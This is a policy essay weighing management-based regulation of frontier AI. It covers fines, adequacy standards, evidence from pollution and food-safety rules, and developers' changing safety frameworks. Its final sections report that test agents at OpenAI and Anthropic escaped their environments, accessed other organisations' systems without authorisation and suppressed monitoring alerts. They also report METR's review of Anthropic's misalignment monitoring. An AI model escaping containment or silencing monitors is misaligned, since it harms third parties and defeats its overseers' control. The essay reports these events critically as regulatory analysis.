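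| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Yes, through the duty to mitigate | No, but the Commission can evaluate models | Partly | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's entry for adequacy is "partly" because the law itself requires developers to mitigate risk, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could still be in breach. But the duty is general, and its effect depends largely on how strictly the Commission interprets it.

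### What the penalties are worth

Legislators reduced the fines in both of the earlier state laws. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York's maximums fell from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million.

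An example with invented figures shows how much the size of the fine matters. Suppose a developer has a global turnover of $20 billion, and its framework requires more safeguards before it releases a new model. Adding them would delay the release by three months and cost the developer $200 million in profit. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, M is −$200 million, so the developer will follow its framework only if P2, the expected penalty for ignoring it, is more than $200 million.

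If there is a 50% chance that a state will catch the developer and impose the full $1 million fine, P2 is $500,000, or 0.25% of the $200 million cost of the delay. Even if California, New York and Illinois were all certain to impose the maximum fine for a first violation, the developer would pay $3 million and save $200 million. California would have to prove 200 separate violations for its fines to equal the cost of the delay.

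The EU's maximum fine would be 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million. With the same 50% chance, the expected fine would be $300 million, so the developer would do better to wait. But if the Commission usually imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the fine would be $60 million, and the developer would release the model even if it were certain to pay. The Commission would also have to show that the early release breached the Act, not just the developer's own framework. Apart from fines, it can threaten to restrict a model's access to the European market.

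The state fines may still be large enough to make developers publish frameworks, which costs little and which the leading companies were already doing. This looks like Coglianese and Lazer's scenario C, where a firm plans willingly but may lose money by acting on its plan. A small fine does little to change whether the firm acts on its plan. It can also make developers cautious about what they promise, since they can be fined for breaking commitments they did not have to make.

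Developers have incentives besides avoiding fines. All three state laws leave other legal duties and remedies in place, so people harmed by a model may still be able to sue under ordinary law. A court might judge a developer more harshly for ignoring its own published safeguards. But liability is a weaker deterrent for the worst disasters, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. It may also be hard to prove that the model caused the harm. Developers have reputations to protect too, since customers, investors and employees can read the frameworks and, in Illinois, will be able to read the audit findings. Reputational pressure works best when outsiders can tell that a developer has broken a promise, which is one reason to protect whistleblowers.

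### Who decides what is adequate

Larger fines would make developers keep their promises but would not make the promises good enough. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, written shortly before the group's August proposal, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is true of the three state laws but less clearly true of EU law, under which the duty to mitigate systemic risk does not depend on what a developer has promised.

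ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards for every developer's framework. Under its proposal, accredited private firms could eventually help check whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework meets those standards. ARI argues that the government's judgment is a matter of public policy because it also shapes future rules.

The case against an adequacy standard follows from the reasons for choosing management-based regulation. If the risks and the best safeguards keep changing, a fixed standard may soon be out of date. If lawmakers set one before anyone knows which safeguards work, developers may spend their effort on the wrong ones or treat a weak minimum as enough. Schuett and colleagues' warning about specific rules applies here, as does Coglianese and Crum's point that regulators often know less than the firms they regulate.

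All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that may become outdated. ARI points out that, as training becomes more efficient, models that use less computing power may eventually match current frontier models. The laws would not count such models as "frontier models", so releasing them would not trigger the duty to publish a risk summary. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

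ARI would have the regulator update the standards on a fixed cycle, using developers' published commitments, independent research and inspection results. The regulator would also review the 10²⁶ threshold. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, because ARI accepts that automation could make progress too fast for the cycle. If the standards missed a danger, officials could order a halt of up to 72 hours and would have to ask a court for any extension.

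ARI would also forbid the regulator to lower the level of safety from one cycle to the next. This would stop companies from lobbying for weaker rules, but it could make an early mistake hard to undo. The regulator could still relax a technical requirement if the public remained just as safe. To judge that, it would need a way to compare levels of safety, but management-based regulation seemed suitable in large part because there is no good measure of safety.

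A regulator could judge adequacy without setting a detailed standard in advance. It could require each developer to show why its safeguards are sufficient, reject weak arguments, and publish its reasons so that other developers know what to expect. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging practices than at writing detailed rules, which supports this option. The small number of developers also makes it more practical than for food or chemical plants. However, it would give officials a lot of discretion, and they would need enough expertise to disagree with the companies that know most about the models.

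## What the evidence shows about results

The best evidence that management-based regulation can reduce harm comes from laws like the one in Massachusetts. During the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring manufacturers to review how they used toxic chemicals and to plan reductions. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants across the country. Plants under the planning laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means preventing waste instead of treating it afterwards.

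A simpler comparison between states would have been much less convincing. Speir's *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a review of a book edited by Coglianese and Nash, reports that releases at first seemed to be falling much faster in states with planning laws. But those states already had lower releases before the laws took effect, which undermined the claim that the laws caused the difference.

Suppose, for example, that the average plant in the planning states released 60 tonnes a year before the laws and 48 tonnes after them, while the average plant elsewhere went from 100 tonnes to 80. Plants in the planning states released 40% less than the others both before and after the laws. Both groups cut their releases by 20%, so there is no sign that the laws had any effect.

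Bennear had data on the same plants over several years, so she could compare how much their releases changed. This removes the effect of constant differences between plants, but not of differences that appear at the same time as the law. For example, a state that passes a planning law may also start inspecting plants more often or help them pay for cleaner equipment.

The data have limits as well. They come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants report their own releases. A plant only has to report a chemical if it makes or uses more than a threshold amount, so it can appear cleaner by reducing its use to just below that amount. Bennear therefore also examined whether plants under the laws reported fewer chemicals. Total weight is a crude measure of harm, since a kilogram of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a kilogram of another.

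### Help, fees and penalties

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) examined a wider set of state pollution prevention programmes, using data on nearly 6,500 manufacturing plants from 1988 to 2003. It found that the programmes reduced a plant's annual toxic releases by 11 to 15% on average.

Bui and Kapon sorted the programmes into six types: technical assistance, educational outreach, grants, awards, filing fees, and penalties for failing to report releases. None of these requires a firm to write a plan, so the reduction should not be credited to planning mandates. The result does show how much else states were doing to reduce the same pollution, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a planning law.

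Technical assistance reduced releases only of chemicals that conventional rules did not already cover, and fees and penalties changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. These findings fit Coglianese and Lazer's view that advice may be enough where firms stand to gain from what they learn, while penalties depend on what the regulator can observe.

Bui and Kapon also found that information spread between plants in the same industry, even across state lines. If planning laws have a similar effect, plants in other states will learn from those that have to plan, and comparing the two groups will understate what the laws achieved. Chemicals regulated under the federal Clean Air Act make up about half of all reported releases by weight, and the inventory often marks them incorrectly. Bui and Kapon warn that earlier estimates of programmes' effects may therefore include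 the effects of that Act. This could bias the estimates in either direction.

Even if Bennear's result is right, it is unclear how far it applies to AI. Plants can estimate their toxic releases every year, and according to Coglianese and Lazer's table, performance standards usually suit harms that are easy to measure better than management-based regulation does. The best evidence for management-based regulation therefore comes from a problem where it is less necessary. The planning laws also relied on firms finding changes that would save them money, whereas a developer that delays a profitable model for safety reasons may save nothing.

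### How much management matters

Requiring better management will help only if management affects the harm. Coglianese and Nash describe how Robert Kagan and colleagues compared pulp and paper mills in four countries: Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Kagan used interviews to divide managers into five types before he looked at the pollution data. The types ranged from "true believers", who did much more than the law required, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic legal duties.

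According to Speir, mills run by "true believers" produced a quarter to a third as much water pollution as mills run by "reluctant compliers". Pollution was more strongly related to management style than to a mill's location, its profitability or the size of its parent company. But Kagan studied only 14 mills. He also found that the industry's largest improvements over time came when governments tightened their standards, and that costs limited even the most committed managers.

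A planning mandate can make a reluctant manager write the same plan as a committed one, but it may not change what the manager cares about. Speir also describes a survey in which managers reported improvements mainly in what the plant itself controlled, such as energy use, recycling, leaks and spills. Large cuts in air and water pollution usually needed investment that only the parent company could approve. The survey is weak evidence because it recorded managers' impressions rather than measured pollution, but it is plausible that plants improved mainly where they didn't need the parent company's approval.

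Coglianese and Nash concluded from the research available to them that management-based strategies could improve environmental performance and deserved more use. But they thought the gains were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to depend mainly on these strategies.

### Food safety after HACCP

The evidence from food safety is mixed. Coglianese and Lazer report that *Salmonella* contamination fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after the USDA introduced its HACCP rule. But in-depth reviews of 47 plants found significant violations in 44, and inspectors often could not judge whether a plan was adequate.

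Both findings can be true. A plant may break several requirements and still be cleaner than it was before it had a plan. The reviewers may also have picked plants where they expected trouble, so the violation rate across the industry may be lower. But *Salmonella* may have fallen for reasons that have little to do with planning. Contamination might already have been declining, or large customers might have been demanding cleaner meat. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes because it has no group of similar plants that were not subject to the rule.

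The USDA's separate limits on *Salmonella* also gave plants that failed the tests a reason to improve, even if their HACCP plans were poor. The fall in contamination is therefore evidence about planning and performance standards together. It may support combining them, but it doesn't show what the HACCP plans achieved on their own.

The FDA's juice rule raises the same difficulty. A 2017 study by Minor and Parrett estimated that the rule had reduced illness from juice, which is closer to the harm the public cares about than a count of violations. However, the rule also requires processors to reduce the most important harmful microbes at least 100,000-fold, by whatever method they choose. None of the American state laws on frontier AI contains a comparable target.

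### Disasters too rare to count

There is less evidence on chemical accidents. Speir notes that the book he reviewed could describe only the expected benefits of the EPA's accident rule, because its actual effect on safety was still uncertain. Accident reports collected under the rule did confirm that more hazardous sites had more accidents, and more serious ones. They also showed that sites whose parent companies carried more debt had more accidents. Regulators can use these findings to decide where to send inspectors.

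In its full 2018 report on high-hazard industries, the National Academies committee that classed management-based rules as "macro-means" did not find that one type of rule was generally better than another. It advised regulators to choose according to the problem, the firms and the regulator's own capacity, and stressed that rules meant to prevent rare catastrophes are hard to evaluate.

The difficulty is greater when there are only a few firms. Suppose five AI developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a law halves that to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 61% without the law and 78% with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the law had worked. Regulators would have to look at near misses, test results and the quality of safeguards instead.

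### Mines and banks

A firm can also have a system that is good on paper but fails in practice. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009), Gunningham and Sinclair studied Australian mining companies that used the same corporate safety system at different mines. The system worked at some mines, but at others workers distrusted management and doubted the company's commitment to safety, and people followed the procedures only superficially. Head office had done most of what a regulator could ask for, so a review of its documents would not have revealed the difference between mines.

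An AI safety framework also depends on staff who report problems and believe that managers will act. Whistleblower protection may help, but it mostly applies after that trust has broken down. To find out whether a framework worked, a regulator would have to talk to the people running the tests as well as read the framework.

Banking before the 2008 financial crisis shows a more basic failure. Regulators let some large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. The banks knew their business better than the regulators did, which is the usual argument for management-based regulation. But a bank that estimated low risks could hold less capital and earn a higher return on it. Julia Black's *Paradoxes and Failures* (2012) examines how regulators came to rely on banks' internal controls and models, and how badly that reliance served them in the crisis.

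The banks had a financial interest in reaching a particular answer, and sometimes they were wrong about their own risks. An AI developer has a similar interest when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. But bank capital rules turned a model's output into a required amount of capital, while most AI frameworks leave far more to judgement. That gives a developer more room to respond sensibly to something its tests missed, but makes a self-serving decision harder to prove.

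### The early record in AI

Nobody has measured whether the new AI laws reduce harm. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The evidence so far covers what developers promise, how outsiders judge their work, and what governments do when something goes wrong.

Developers have loosened some of their promises and extended others. OpenAI's 2025 framework revision allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's revision that year added harmful manipulation to the risks the company would assess.

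Anthropic's changes have caused a more public argument. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin also called a separate "frontier compliance framework" weaker and said it had no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed to costly steps the company had taken for safety, including strong safeguards against biological misuse and delaying the release of Mythos.

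Amodei's defence is consistent with the case for management-based regulation, which depends on firms being able to change their plans. But the commitment to stop was the one most likely to cost Anthropic money, and no law prevented the company from withdrawing it. Anthropic's separate document for compliance is what Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts for a firm that wants to limit what a regulator can enforce, though this does not prove that it was Anthropic's motive.

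Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further changes to the policy, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. New thresholds can be improvements, but frequent changes make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer has kept its commitments.

### What outside reviewers found

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of the same report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training, and found the report far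 from adequate for confidently ruling out the danger. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This distinction matters for judging a management system because low risk that depends mainly on what models cannot yet do may disappear with the next model, even if the developer follows its plan perfectly. A regulator that checked only whether Anthropic had written and published its assessment would have missed this distinction.

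The review also differed from a public inspection in its terms. METR's reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. It did neither, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change during the company's checks. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but another developer might use such powers.

METR had much more access for its next piece of work, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic could therefore disagree about whether an "if-then" commitment had come into effect, even with much the same evidence.

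The public cannot easily settle such a disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is real, and publishing the material could itself make AI more dangerous. A government reviewer with enough expertise and access to the full evidence could check it properly while keeping it confidential.

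### Lawsuits and investigations

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

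The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but he does not specify in that passage whether he means the company's published safety framework. The unfair competition law can also cover conduct that breaks other laws, so the case could still involve SB 53. For now, the case is better evidence that older laws can apply to AI developers than that SB 53 works.

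The older laws may also be a stronger deterrent, because OpenAI could lose far more from an order to give up profits or change how it tests models than from SB 53's fines. Bonta's allegations are unproven, however, and OpenAI disputes how he has presented the problem. Its spokesman said the suit singled out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

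Those reports may become evidence against the companies that write them, as Coors's findings about its beer fumes did. Boone notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators full details of its incidents. If it did refuse, the state has reason to punish that more heavily than the disclosure.

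European regulators have moved more slowly. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described a reported inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic by the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. Some lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers what happened, because it has a research exemption. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early December that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month. If it does, it may have to decide whether the Act covers a model that a developer is only testing.
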